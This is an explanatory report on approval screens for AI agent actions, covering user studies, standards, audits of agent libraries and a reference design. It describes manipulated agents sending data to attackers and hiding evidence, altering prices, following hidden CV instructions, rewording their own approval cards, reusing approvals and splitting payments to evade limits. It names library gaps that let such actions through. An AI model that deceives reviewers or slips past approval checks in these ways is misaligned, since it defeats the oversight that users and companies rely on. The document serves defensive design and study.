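Explanations that resembled expert writing kept the most trust. The two combinations with the largest gains both paired a neutral tone with citations or statistics, while flattery and emotional language generally did worse. This is awkward for reviewers because honest professional writing often has the same features.

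Participants also chose the main reason for each rating. They named the explanation in about 65% of cases, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When participants named their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

The near-equality does not hold for the whole study. Across all the questions, participants trusted correct answers about 0.37 points more. The difference also varied greatly with the subject:

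| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low difficulty | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

On the hardest questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones, by 0.20 points. This fits the cost-benefit account, since people could use what they already knew to reject wrong answers to easy questions, but checking a difficult medical claim would have taken far more work.

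Fan and colleagues call high trust in wrong answers a successful attack, but they measured trust ratings, not the share of wrong answers that people would have acted on. Someone who rates their trust in an answer at 4.5 out of 7 might use it, check it or ignore it. A reviewer at an approval screen has to accept or refuse, and may treat a doubtful payment very differently from a doubtful change to a draft.

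The study also had no condition without explanations, so it is unclear how much participants would have trusted the answers alone. Its main finding is only that participants who relied on the explanation could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Three in four answers were wrong, an unusual mix that may also have affected the ratings. Average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session.

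### Working with a compromised agent

An agent's user has given it a job and wants it done, an important feature that exam questions and headlines leave out. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people working with agents that the researchers had manipulated. Most participants were experienced users, and 39% worked in IT or technical jobs.

The researchers built nine realistic scenarios, and each participant completed three. In one, a recruitment agent ranked job candidates after reading a CV that contained hidden instructions. In another, an email agent sent personal information to an attacker and then deleted the evidence. In a third, a travel agent added $10 to the price of one ride service to make a competitor look cheaper. Participants did not know the study was about security.

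Afterwards, a questionnaire asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. The researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. They had also assigned each participant at random to one of three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Noticed something odd | Technical experts | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
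| Reminder beside every response | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts after suspicious output | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Far fewer participants understood what had happened. With the notice at the start, 2.7% correctly described the attack, and with the interrupting alert 17.2% did.

More prominent warnings appear to help, but even with the strongest one, three-quarters of the responses showed no sign of suspicion. The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious. A real product may lack this advantage because it would need software that can recognise suspicious output, and the user would get no alert if that software missed an attack.

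The percentages are less certain than they look. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people but report groups of 183, 60 and 60 in their results. They also count 85 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, which may include anyone who noticed at least one of the three attacks. Every group received a warning, so the study does not show what effect the opening notice had. Because every scenario contained an attack, it is also unclear how often people would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong.

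The alert helped most where users could easily check the output. In the cover-letter scenario, where the attack left a strange spelling in the text, the share of participants who noticed the attack rose from 6.3% with the opening notice to 40% with the alert. In the web-search scenario, it rose from 9.8% to 50%. It rose only from 9.3% to 15% for the email agent and from 7.9% to 15% for the travel agent. If the alert group had 60 people, each alert figure is based on only about 20 participants. Still, the pattern matches the cost-benefit account, because an interruption reminds people that something may be wrong but leaves them to find it.

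People were not much more observant when they knew a task was important. Participants rated the consequences of an error as most severe in the medical scenario (4.33 out of 5), but only 7.3% noticed the attack there. In terms of the inequality, a large possible loss may not prompt a check if people think an error is very unlikely. Many participants were also focused on finishing the task, and some said they had not seen the warnings.

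Participants who saw the reminders or alerts but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards. One IT professional said that the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". A warning can evidently lead people to think the system is monitoring for problems for them, which gives them another reason not to check.

### Expertise and confidence

Technical expertise gave no visible protection in this study. Experts noticed slightly less than other participants under all three warnings. When an agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the technical professionals noticed anything odd, compared with 8.1% of other users. Li and colleagues think experts focused on the quality of the agent's work and took for granted how the agent had produced it. But the gaps in the table are only about three to four percentage points, and the researchers report no significance test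 for them, so they are weak evidence that experts do worse.

Evidence on education and age is contradictory. In the study by Li and colleagues, participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed fewer attacks than those with less education (4.6% versus 10.7%), and people under 35 noticed more than older people (9.4% versus 5.5%). Fan and colleagues found almost the reverse. Their more educated participants lowered their trust more than the others did when an answer was wrong, and the youngest group barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones.

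Differences between the two tasks may explain some of this. General education can help someone recognise a wrong answer to an exam question, but it is less useful for spotting a hidden instruction in a CV. Neither study supports choosing reviewers by age or qualifications.

Participants who trusted the agent's output less during a task noticed attacks in 23.2% of cases, compared with 7.0% for the others. However, people who notice something odd will naturally report less trust, so the lower trust may be a result of noticing. Attitudes recorded before the tasks are a better test of what protects people. Participants who felt highly able to spot problems with AI noticed 8.0% of the attacks, about the same as less confident participants (8.9%).

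## What must an approval screen guarantee, and do current products guarantee it?

An approval screen must show the reviewer the call that will run, and the host must then run only that call. Both guarantees come from older systems for signing documents and approving payments. Approval systems for agents need further guarantees, because an agent might answer its own request, reuse an old approval or keep asking until the reviewer gives in. In an audit of ten software packages for building or running agents, about half of the approval mechanisms tested could run a different call from the one approved, and none limited the number of requests.

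### Signatures and payments

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a particular file. But if the signing software displays one contract and sends another to be signed, the signature is valid for a contract the signer never saw. Security engineers call the rule against this "what you see is what you sign". Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, notes that attackers have repeatedly broken this rule with signed documents. Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, follow it by sending transaction details directly from a secure chip to their own display, so malware on the computer cannot alter them on the way.

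European law has a similar rule for online payments. A bank must normally ask the customer for at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone, which together produce an authentication code. Under the "dynamic linking" rule in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389*, the bank must also tell the customer the amount and the payee, and the code must be valid only for that amount and payee. If a customer approves €80 for a bookshop and malware changes the payee, the code becomes invalid.

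Several of its other provisions address problems that agents also raise:

- The bank may accept each code only once.
- After at most five failed attempts in a row, the bank must block further attempts, at least temporarily.
- A breach of one kind of proof must not make the others unreliable.
- The bank may skip the check for payments of up to €30, but only while the unchecked payments total no more than €100 or number no more than five.
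- Customers can list payees they trust and then pay them without the check, but creating or changing the list requires it.

The current consolidated text dates from 12 September 2023. The EU is replacing the wider payments law that the regulation belongs to. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the new rules would apply from about the end of 2028.

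Dynamic linking protects only two values, which is too few for most tool calls. If the screen for the weekly report showed and protected only the subject and the main recipient, it would miss the second address. For an agent, the approval has to cover every value in the call.

### Consent Integrity

Weng argues that agents make the old problem harder in two ways. First, an agent under suspicion often words its own approval request, whereas a hardware wallet protects against a compromised computer by using a separate, trusted display. Second, a payment is easy to read once decoded, but an agent's action may reach the host as a low-level command that someone has disguised.

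Weng's proposed standard, Consent Integrity, sets four conditions for every consequential action A:

1. **Truthful rendering.** The reviewer sees R(A), a display that trusted software computes from A itself and not from anything the agent says about it.
2. **Faithfulness.** R(A) includes every fact about A that matters for security. Weng's list covers network destinations, running downloaded code, reading passwords or keys, irreversible deletion, gaining extra privileges, and writing outside the agent's working folder.
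3. **Trusted path.** The display and the reviewer's answer travel over a channel that the agent cannot draw on, cover up or answer.
4. **Binding.** No other action A′ runs under the consent the reviewer gave for R(A).

The first two conditions are easy to confuse. If the host computed a card from the email call but showed only the subject line, the card would meet the first condition and fail the second.

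No host can fully meet the second condition, because no software can work out what every program will do. A compiled program, for instance, may give almost no indication of its effects before it runs. Weng therefore keeps the other three conditions but weakens this one to fit whatever analysis software the host uses. The screen must show every relevant fact that the software can reliably extract. If the software cannot classify something, the screen must label it uninspectable or high-risk. The aim is to prevent "silent approval bypasses", in which a dangerous action runs after approval although the screen neither reported the danger nor indicated that the software could not classify the action.

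Weng built a prototype of the analysis software and tested it on two public collections of commands. GTFOBins catalogues ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and tldr contains examples of normal use.

| Result | Misuse (1,330 commands) | Normal use (28,798 commands) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompted the user | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Marked uninspectable (included in the row above) | 59.5% | 87.0% |

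The prototype missed its target of zero silent bypasses. It also identified a specific danger in only 405 of the misuse commands, about 30%, and stopped most of the others with a warning that it could not inspect them. Under this policy, a developer doing ordinary work would see that warning most of the time.

Both problems come from the prototype's list of trusted programs. Every misuse command that passed without a warning ran through a program on the list, and most of the normal commands that the prototype could not inspect used a program that was not on it. A longer list would reduce the warnings but let more misuse through. Weng concludes that software that only inspects commands before they run can be tuned to balance the two errors but cannot avoid both.

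The prototype covers only part of the standard. Weng assumes that every consequential action passes through the host's checks and that a trusted path exists, but the prototype implements neither. If an agent can run commands by another route, it can bypass even a perfect screen.

### An agent that can reuse an approval or ask again

Kodathala and colleagues define seven properties that an approval needs. Some overlap with Weng's conditions, while others concern what happens over repeated requests. The table combines the two lists and applies them to the weekly report:

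| Requirement | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Truthful and faithful display | The reviewer sees only the boss's address |
| Trusted path | The agent answers "yes" on the reviewer's behalf |
| Binding | The second recipient appears after the reviewer has approved |
| Single use | One approval sends the report twice |
| Limited standing permissions | Permission for "similar emails" covers a new recipient |
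| Verifiable receipt | The company cannot later prove what the user approved |
| Limits on requests | The agent asks until the user accepts |

Kodathala and colleagues define binding with a digest, a short fingerprint that software computes from the call. Changing any value in the call changes the digest. If the reviewer approves a call Δ, the approval stores its digest h(Δ), and the host may run a call Δ′ under that approval only if:

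h(Δ′) = h(Δ)

Adding a recipient to an approved email changes its digest, so the host refuses to send it. A repeat of the same email has the same digest and passes this check, so approvals must also be single-use. Each approval carries a random number and an expiry time, and the host marks it as used when it runs the call.

A verifiable receipt lets an outsider check an approval later. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the user's phone signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. Some logs instead use a secret key shared by the writer and the checker. These logs are less convincing in a dispute because anyone who can check an entry could also have forged it.

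Finally, the host must limit how many requests an agent can make and how many can be waiting at once. It must also merge duplicate requests and lock the agent out after repeated refusals, much as a bank blocks a customer after five failed attempts.

### What the formal proofs establish

Kodathala and colleagues checked a mathematical model of their design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols over any number of sessions. In the model, the hostile agent sees everything the host returns and can send the host any message.

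Tamarin proved that a call runs under an approval only if the reviewer approved that call beforehand, and that each approval runs at most one call. It also proved that an outsider who checks a receipt will accept it only if the user's device signed exactly that approval. The researchers then ran the same checks on weaker designs:

| Design | Runs only what the reviewer approved | At most one use | Sound receipt |
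|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Card worded by the agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval of a session, not a call | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Full design without single use | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full design with a shared secret key | Yes | Yes | No |

The proof of single use needs no special assumptions. The proof that the host runs only what the reviewer approved needs three:

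- The reviewer decides from the trusted fields on the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the user can register the first device that approves requests. Otherwise the agent could register its own and approve its own calls.
- The page that shows the card is honest. The phone's security hardware signs a value without displaying it, so a dishonest page could show one call and obtain a signature for another.

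When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The first assumption matters most for the screen's design. Without it, the agent can request a payment of 500 to an attacker and describe it as a payment of 5 to Alice. The reviewer believes the description and approves. The phone signs the digest of the larger payment, so the receipt is valid and would count as evidence that the user approved a payment they never intended.

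This assumption is about how people behave, so software cannot enforce it while the explanation is on the screen. There is reason to doubt it, because participants in the study by Fan and colleagues relied heavily on explanations, although they had no trusted record to check instead.

The proofs also apply only to a formal model, so a programming error in a real host could break a guarantee they establish. They do not cover any text that a standing permission leaves the agent free to write.

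### Ten agent packages

Kodathala and colleagues also audited how ten existing packages handle approval. Most are libraries that developers use to build agents. The researchers ran tests on nine of them, with a simple stand-in for the language model, and assessed the tenth, the agent OpenClaw, by reading its code. One library, smolagents, had no built-in approval at all. The table shows the mechanisms on which the researchers could test binding or limits on requests:

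| Approval mechanism | Binding | Single use | Limits on requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Partial | Fail |
| LangGraph | Fail | Partial | Fail |
| Google ADK | Partial | Partial | Fail |
| Agno | Fail | Partial | Fail |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Partial | Fail |
| CrewAI, approval before a tool call | Fail (low severity) | Pass | Not tested |
| AutoGen, approval of code | Pass | Pass | Not tested |
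| AutoGen, general user input | Not applicable | Not applicable | Fail |
| Model Context Protocol Python SDK | Pass | Not applicable | Fail |

Of the eight mechanisms tested for binding, three passed, Google's library partly passed and four failed. To pass, a mechanism had to run the approved values even if someone who could resume the paused session or edit its stored data tried to change them. Google's library prevented changes by someone resuming the session, but not by someone editing the stored data. Agno was one of the four that failed. Other researchers had already reported the problem in earlier versions, and Kodathala and colleagues found it again in 3.1.3, the latest release they tested.

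Five mechanisms received only a partial mark for single use. An approval normally worked for only one call, but it worked again if someone restored the session to an earlier state. This could happen without an attacker, for example if a developer restores a session after a crash and the agent repeats a payment.

None of the seven mechanisms tested for volume limited the number of approval requests. In five of the libraries, a single model turn could leave 20 requests waiting for the reviewer.

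The researchers also found no library that produces a signed record an outsider could verify, though they judged this by reading the code and documentation, not by testing. Approvals are typically stored only as a yes-or-no entry in the session's data. Most of the libraries also leave developers to build the approval screen, and only OpenClaw came with a card designed to resist disguised text.

How serious the failures are depends on what a manipulated agent can reach. Kodathala and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the agent's whole machine. An agent that can only send email has no obvious way to edit its own session data, but one that can run commands on the same machine might be able to. Developers can close several of the gaps by building their own approval screen from the call, giving each approval an expiry time and letting only a trusted service resume sessions. The library's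 approval feature does none of this by default.

Two designs made specifically for approval did better. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit binds each approval to the whole action, accepts it only once, and does not count a language model's output as human approval. It leaves limits on the number of requests to the host, and in the test it accepted 50 pending requests. Google's Agent Payments Protocol withstood every attack on binding the researchers tried. But its sample card shows a name that the merchant chooses, while the protocol binds the payment to a separate identifier, so two different payees can look the same to the user.

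### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Kodathala and colleagues wrote test procedures for the best-known coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) but did not run them, so the audit does not cover these products. Researchers have reported that some released agent products asked for approval of one action and then ran another.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes an example of an approval prompt for running a project's tests. The prompt shows the exact command, `npm test`, and a short description, "Run the test suite". The description is an interpretation of the command that the host will run, but nothing in the example marks it as less reliable than the command, so a reviewer who cannot read commands may well decide from the description alone.

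The software around the model enforces the permission rules, so the model cannot grant itself access by writing that it has permission. If the software cannot fully parse a command, it asks the user instead of treating the command as harmless, much as Weng recommends. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

The same prompt includes an option to stop asking about `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any further text. If the user chooses it, the rule also applies to future sessions in the same code repository. Claude Code includes such an option only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. The rule is still much broader than the standing permissions Kodathala and colleagues propose, which expire and fix every value except those the user has explicitly left open within a limit.

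A rule that blocks a command or requires approval for it can also fail, because it matches the command's text. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the rule may not match if the same program is started in a different way. The company therefore advises against treating such rules as a security boundary and recommends a sandbox for strict limits on file and network access.

In many sessions, no person sees an approval prompt. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Kodathala and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic announcement that this mode is now the default. An automated approver needs a truthful record as much as a person does, because it can only judge what it receives.

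### What the Model Context Protocol asks of clients

The Model Context Protocol leaves much of the responsibility for approval to the client, the application that connects the agent to outside servers. The specification recommends that users see a tool's inputs and be able to refuse the call. It also lets a server ask the user a question through the client, a feature called elicitation. One version displays a form. The specification directs sensitive requests to another version, which sends the user to a web address so that the client does not handle the answer. It also recommends that clients limit how often servers can ask.

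Kodathala and colleagues tested the form version in the protocol's Python library, which passed the server's text to the client unchanged. In one test, the server sent identical approval requests for two payments that differed in amount and recipient, and both payments went through when the user accepted. The library had passed the audit's test for binding because the values stay on the server, where neither the agent nor the client can change them, but this does not help a user whose form never showed those values.

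A client could reduce the risk by labelling the form as the server's text and using it only for harmless questions, such as which date format the user prefers. For a payment, the client would need the actual values.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The system must enable the people in charge to:

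- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

The duty covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally be high-risk, while one that emails a weekly report generally would not. The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but a later law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), it will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

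Article 14 gives some support to truthful rendering, although it does not mention approval screens, binding or receipts. A provider could hardly claim that people can interpret an agent's actions correctly if the screen leaves out a recipient. The article also requires more than a truthful screen can provide, because it concerns what the person understands. Weng's standard guarantees that the display is accurate but not that people understand it, a question Weng leaves to future studies.

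## How is an approval screen built from the host's records?

The host turns the pending tool call into a single stored description. It applies the user's policy to that same description, shows it to the reviewer, ties the reviewer's decision to it and runs the call from it. Nothing the agent writes afterwards can change what the reviewer saw or what runs.

Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up, a reference design that creates the approval screen from the host's records. They call it deliberately conventional, since most of its parts come from earlier approval systems, including one by Microsoft.

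### Putting the call in a standard form

In Agent Step-Up, a gateway handles approvals. This program runs on a different machine from the agent and holds the credentials for the mail server, the files and the payment accounts. The agent has only a token that identifies its session, so it must ask the gateway to send the weekly report. The agent can attach an explanation to its request, but the gateway leaves that text out of the stored description.

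The gateway first checks the call against the tool's schema, which lists every field the tool accepts and its type. It refuses any call that contains an unlisted field, because an agent could otherwise add one that affects the action but that the screen has no rule for displaying. A payment may contain only one amount and one currency, and the gateway never adds amounts together, so a second figure cannot make a large payment look small.

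Next, the gateway rewrites the values in a standard form. For example, it puts email addresses in lower case, expands file paths to full length and stores a command as a list of words. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a similar proposal, requires that equivalent actions always have identical descriptions, whichever agent software they came from. This is realistic for email addresses but not for every command, because two very different commands can delete the same file.

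The finished description also names the user, agent and session, and gives an expiry time. It assigns the action to one of eight categories, such as reading, sending, paying or deleting. It lists the action's targets, meaning every recipient, account, file path and web address in the call. Sending the weekly report has two targets, the boss's address and the one the agent added.

The gateway then computes the description's digest with a hash function, which always gives the same short code for the same text and makes it infeasible to find a different text with that code. If Δ is the description, the digest is:

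h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. JCS is a standard for writing structured data with the fields in a fixed order and the numbers in a fixed format. Without such a standard, two programs could describe the same email with the fields in different orders and get different digests.

Kodathala and colleagues found a small problem of this kind in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which writes decimal numbers in Python's format. For three of five sample numbers, a checker written in another language would compute a different digest. This error is safe because it makes the checker reject a valid approval and does not let a wrong call through.

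### Deciding whether to ask

The gateway's policy allows the call, refuses it or sends it to the reviewer. Agent Step-Up can require review when an action is destructive, a payment exceeds a set amount or a recipient is new. It checks every target for new recipients. If it checked only the main recipient of the weekly report, it would find the boss's familiar address and might send the email without showing a card.

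The policy also has to consider actions together. By default, the gateway asks for approval again once a user's agents exceed five non-read actions or $200 within ten minutes. This stops an agent from splitting a large payment into small ones that each need no approval. In a scripted test with no human reviewers, splitting always succeeded without the limit and never with it.

The agent's own claims are a poor basis for skipping approval. In another scripted test, the policy allowed the agent to save something to its memory because the agent said a user had asked it to. The gateway could not check that claim.

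Microsoft published a more general format for such policies, the Agent Control Specification, in June 2026. Microsoft says the host can consult a policy at eight points in an agent's work, including just before a tool call runs. The policy receives the tool's name and values, plus whatever else the host supplies about the session, so it can treat a message differently once the agent has read a confidential document. The policy can allow the call, warn, deny it or escalate it. The specification is designed to fail closed, meaning that an error in the check does not count as permission.

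Microsoft gives the example of an email agent that may not write to anyone outside the company. If the attacker's address were external, this kind of rule would stop the weekly report before a reviewer saw it, provided the rule also covered blind copies.

### The card for the weekly report

When the policy requires a decision, the gateway stores the description and gives the agent only a reference number. The agent does not receive the card. The reviewer opens a page that the gateway sends directly to their phone, where the card for the weekly report looks like this:

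| Part of the card | What it shows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Send to", followed by both addresses and the tool's name | The call |
| Risk note | Two recipients, with both addresses | The call |
| Action | The category "send" and both addresses as targets | The schema and the call |
| Values | The blind copy, body, subject and main recipient, each with its type | The call |
| Context | The user, agent, session and expiry time | The gateway |
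| Origin | A statement that the user asked for this, marked as unverified | The agent |
| Digest | The code computed from the description | The gateway |
| Explanation | A sentence about sending the report to the boss, marked as untrusted | The agent |

The second address appears four times before the agent's sentence, which does not mention it. The card cannot show whether the user wanted a second recipient, so the reviewer still has to compare the recipients with the original request.

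### Rules for displaying an action

**The title lists every target.** Tools can accept recipients in several fields, and an agent can put an unwanted recipient in a field that people rarely look at. The gateway collects addresses by their type, not by the name of the field, so a blind copy is as prominent as the main recipient. It treats bank accounts, files and web addresses the same way.

The card puts text in quotation marks and labels each value with its type, because the word "true" and the yes-or-no setting *true* can look the same on a screen but have different effects.

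**Different actions should look different.** Types and quotation marks help with this, but the rule applies to the whole card. If two calls can produce the same card, approving it doesn't show which call the reviewer meant. Agent Step-Up's automated tests generate many descriptions and check that those with different digests always produce different cards.

**The gateway reveals hidden and overlong content.** Some characters are invisible or change the order in which text appears, and the important part of a long value can fall off the screen. The gateway replaces unusual characters with visible codes and flags them. It replaces a long stretch of blank space with a marker and a count. For other long values, it shows the beginning, a warning and a button to expand the rest.

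**The card separates the agent's names from trusted labels.** An agent may be able to name a value so that it resembles one of the card's own labels, such as a sign that something has been verified. The card therefore shows these names only in the section for values, each with a fixed prefix. The form in the Model Context Protocol's Python library doesn't separate them. When Kodathala and colleagues tested it, text imitating a trusted label reached the user's application unchanged while the tool paid a different account.

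**The card adds a warning to commands that contain a program.** Some commands start a general-purpose interpreter and pass it a program to run. The reviewer can't tell from the interpreter's name what the program does.

Agent Step-Up also keeps the agent's explanation closed until the reviewer opens it. The page never redraws a card that is already on the screen, because redrawing it could change the text while someone is reading. Other websites cannot embed the page.

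### From the decision to the action

The reviewer approves with a passkey, a secret key held on their phone that they unlock with, for example, a fingerprint. The phone signs a code that the gateway computes from five items:

c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, h, id, n, g}))

The tag identifies this kind of approval, h is the digest of the call, id is the number of the request, and n is a random number used only once. The last item, g, is the digest of any permission the reviewer has given for similar actions, and is empty if there is none. Each item has its own named field because joining them without separators would be ambiguous. For instance, "12" followed by "3" gives the same text as "1" followed by "23".

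The gateway checks the signature with the matching public key. It also checks that the signature came from its own approval page and that the phone verified the user. If all three checks pass, it stores the signature as a receipt.

A new user needs a one-time link to register their first passkey. The link reaches them outside the agent's channels, so the agent cannot register its own passkey.

To run the approved call, the agent sends back the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the description it stored earlier, ensuring that two simultaneous requests cannot both use the approval. If the action happens on a system outside its control, the gateway can instead issue a short-lived, single-use signed token that is valid only for that digest.

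The host records each step in a log where every entry depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The host must also refuse to act if it cannot write to the log. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from a project for the TYPO3 website-management system, describes code that failed to do this. The code caught any error in storing an approval, noted a warning and carried on, so a destructive tool call could go ahead with no record of who had approved it.

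### If something changes after approval

If the reviewer approves an email to the boss alone and the agent then adds a recipient, the digests no longer match and the gateway sends nothing. To include the second recipient, the agent has to make a new request, which produces a new card.

Kodathala and colleagues tested four post-approval attacks, with a simulated reviewer and 20 trials of each. The attacks replaced the approved values, reused an old approval, extended a standing permission to a new recipient or redirected an approved file path to another file. All four succeeded every time against a system in which the reviewer approved a whole session, and none succeeded against Agent Step-Up. This result is expected from the design, because the gateway no longer uses anything the agent could change. The test confirms that the program works as intended but does not measure how well people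 read the card.

Even when the call is bound, the things it refers to can change after approval. Someone might add members to an approved mailing list before the email is sent, or a file might change before the approved command runs it. In both cases the call would be unchanged, so its digest would be the same.

Teaching slides from UT Austin describe how a host can check that an approval still applies. In their example, an agent asks to act on course material, and the approval expires after 15 minutes. Just before execution, the host confirms that the file's digest is unchanged, that the recipient list still contains only the one student, that no one has attempted the quiz and that the quiz is still unpublished. If any of these has changed, the host stops and prepares a new request. These checks are harder to automate than a digest comparison because a developer has to decide in advance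 which facts matter for each tool.

Weng handles changed files differently. When a command runs a local script, Weng's software reads the script as well as the command. It also tracks files that came from the internet, and if the agent later runs one, the screen describes the action as running downloaded code.

### Permission for similar actions

A reviewer who receives many routine requests may want to approve several at once. Agent Step-Up offers an "allow similar" box on some cards. If the reviewer ticks it, the gateway builds a standing permission from the approved call, without letting the agent propose the terms, and the phone signs the permission together with the approval.

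| Part of a later call | What the permission allows |
|---|---|
| Tool and session | The same ones only |
| Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses | Exactly as approved |
| Amount | May vary up to a limit, if the permission says so |
| Free text, such as the body of an email | May vary up to a maximum length, if the permission says so |
| All other values | Exactly as approved |

The permission also expires at a set time and limits the number of uses and the total amount. It does not override the limit of five actions or $200 in ten minutes. Once the agent reaches that limit, the reviewer sees a card again.

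If the reviewer ticked the box on an email to the boss, the agent could send the boss another email with different text in the same session, but it could not add a blind copy. Next week's report would probably need a new approval, because the agent would be in a new session by then. These limits make the permission fairly safe but less useful for the routine tasks that people might want to approve in advance.

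Free text is the weak point because an agent that can vary the body of an email can send the boss anything that fits within the length limit, including false statements or confidential material.

The simulations suggest that standing permissions can help or harm, depending on the reviewer. One scripted attack tried to use a permission for status emails to reach a new recipient. A simulated reviewer who usually noticed changes let the attack through 20% of the time when every email had its own card, and never when the permission was available. For a simulated reviewer who often approved without reading, the permission raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 70%. Kodathala and colleagues attribute the increase to one careless approval also covering later uses. They chose the reviewers' error rates, so these figures illustrate the risk but do not estimate its size.

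It is also unclear how much work standing permissions would save. The researchers tried them on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, but the permissions made no difference because none of the benchmark's user tasks repeats a similar action.

### Microsoft's action-bound approvals

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit places a control layer between agents and their tools. Microsoft says the Model Context Protocol has no built-in point where a host applies a policy before a call runs.

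The toolkit's approval design dates from June 2026. Kodathala and colleagues tested the code and report that it has much the same core as Agent Step-Up. It hashes a standard form of the whole action, uses up the approval when the action runs, refuses the action if any check fails and keeps a chained log. Of the designs by others that they tested, they call this one the strongest.

The design's main gap is that it leaves the screen to whoever builds the host. A developer could bind every approval correctly and still show the reviewer a sentence written by the agent that omits the second recipient of the weekly report. The reviewer also does not sign the approval, so the log is the only evidence of the decision.

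### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to AP2's website, today's payment systems are built on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted site, which is no longer true when an agent makes the purchase.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a purchase in which the user is present as follows:

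1. The shopping agent chooses the goods, and the merchant returns a signed statement of the final order.
2. The agent prepares two documents called mandates, one for the order and one for the payment, and passes them to a "trusted surface".
3. The trusted surface shows the user what they are buying and obtains a signature.
4. The merchant checks that the signed mandate contains the digest of the order it issued. The companies handling the payment check the payment mandate.
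5. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

As with trusted rendering, the trusted surface must run on ordinary, predictable code, without a language model. In AP2, the merchant also signs the order, so the agent cannot change the price or the goods without invalidating the signature. UCP, a shopping standard that works with AP2, requires the mandate to contain the full order, including the merchant's signature. Most tool calls lack this protection. For an email, no second party confirms the details before the reviewer sees them.

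If the user will not be present for a purchase, they sign an open mandate, AP2's version of a standing permission, which sets conditions for the purchase. The mandate contains the agent's public key, so only that agent can use it, and the specification recommends the shortest practical expiry time. The agent later signs the order, and the merchant and payment companies check that the order meets the conditions.

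Under the specification, the agent may not use an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But the agent itself has to follow this rule, and AP2 otherwise treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the rule offers little protection unless another party enforces it. When Kodathala and colleagues tested the sample code, the agent could not change a payee or currency fixed in the mandate, but two payments that were each below the budget could together exceed it unless the developer kept a running total.

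| | Agent Step-Up | Microsoft's toolkit | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | Any tool call sent to the gateway | Any tool call sent to the toolkit | Purchases |
| Approval is tied to | The whole call | The whole call | The order and its payment |
| Screen | Gateway draws it from the call | Developer decides | Trusted surface, with sample code |
| Reviewer's signature | Yes | No | Yes |
| Standing permission | Fixed recipients, limited text and amounts | None in the tested design | Open mandate with conditions |

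### Schemas, coverage and trust in the host

On a laptop, the gateway took only about 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval, not counting the network or the reviewer's time. With simulated reviewers, agents using it completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks. Setting up the system and keeping it secure take more effort.

Someone has to write a schema for every tool and keep it up to date. Agent Step-Up always asks for approval when a tool has no schema, so a company that connected many tools without schemas would get a prompt for every call to them. A wrong schema can do more damage than a missing one. If a developer declared the blind-copy field as ordinary text, the second address would still appear among the values but not in the title, and the check for new recipients would skip it.

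The gateway must also handle every consequential action. If the agent's machine holds the mail password, the agent can send the report without an approval card appearing. Weng suggests using the operating system's sandbox to block other routes to files, programs and the network. The approval screen itself can also lack a necessary check. The project described by TYPO3 had two places where a reviewer could approve an agent's action, and only one checked that the action was still the one under review.

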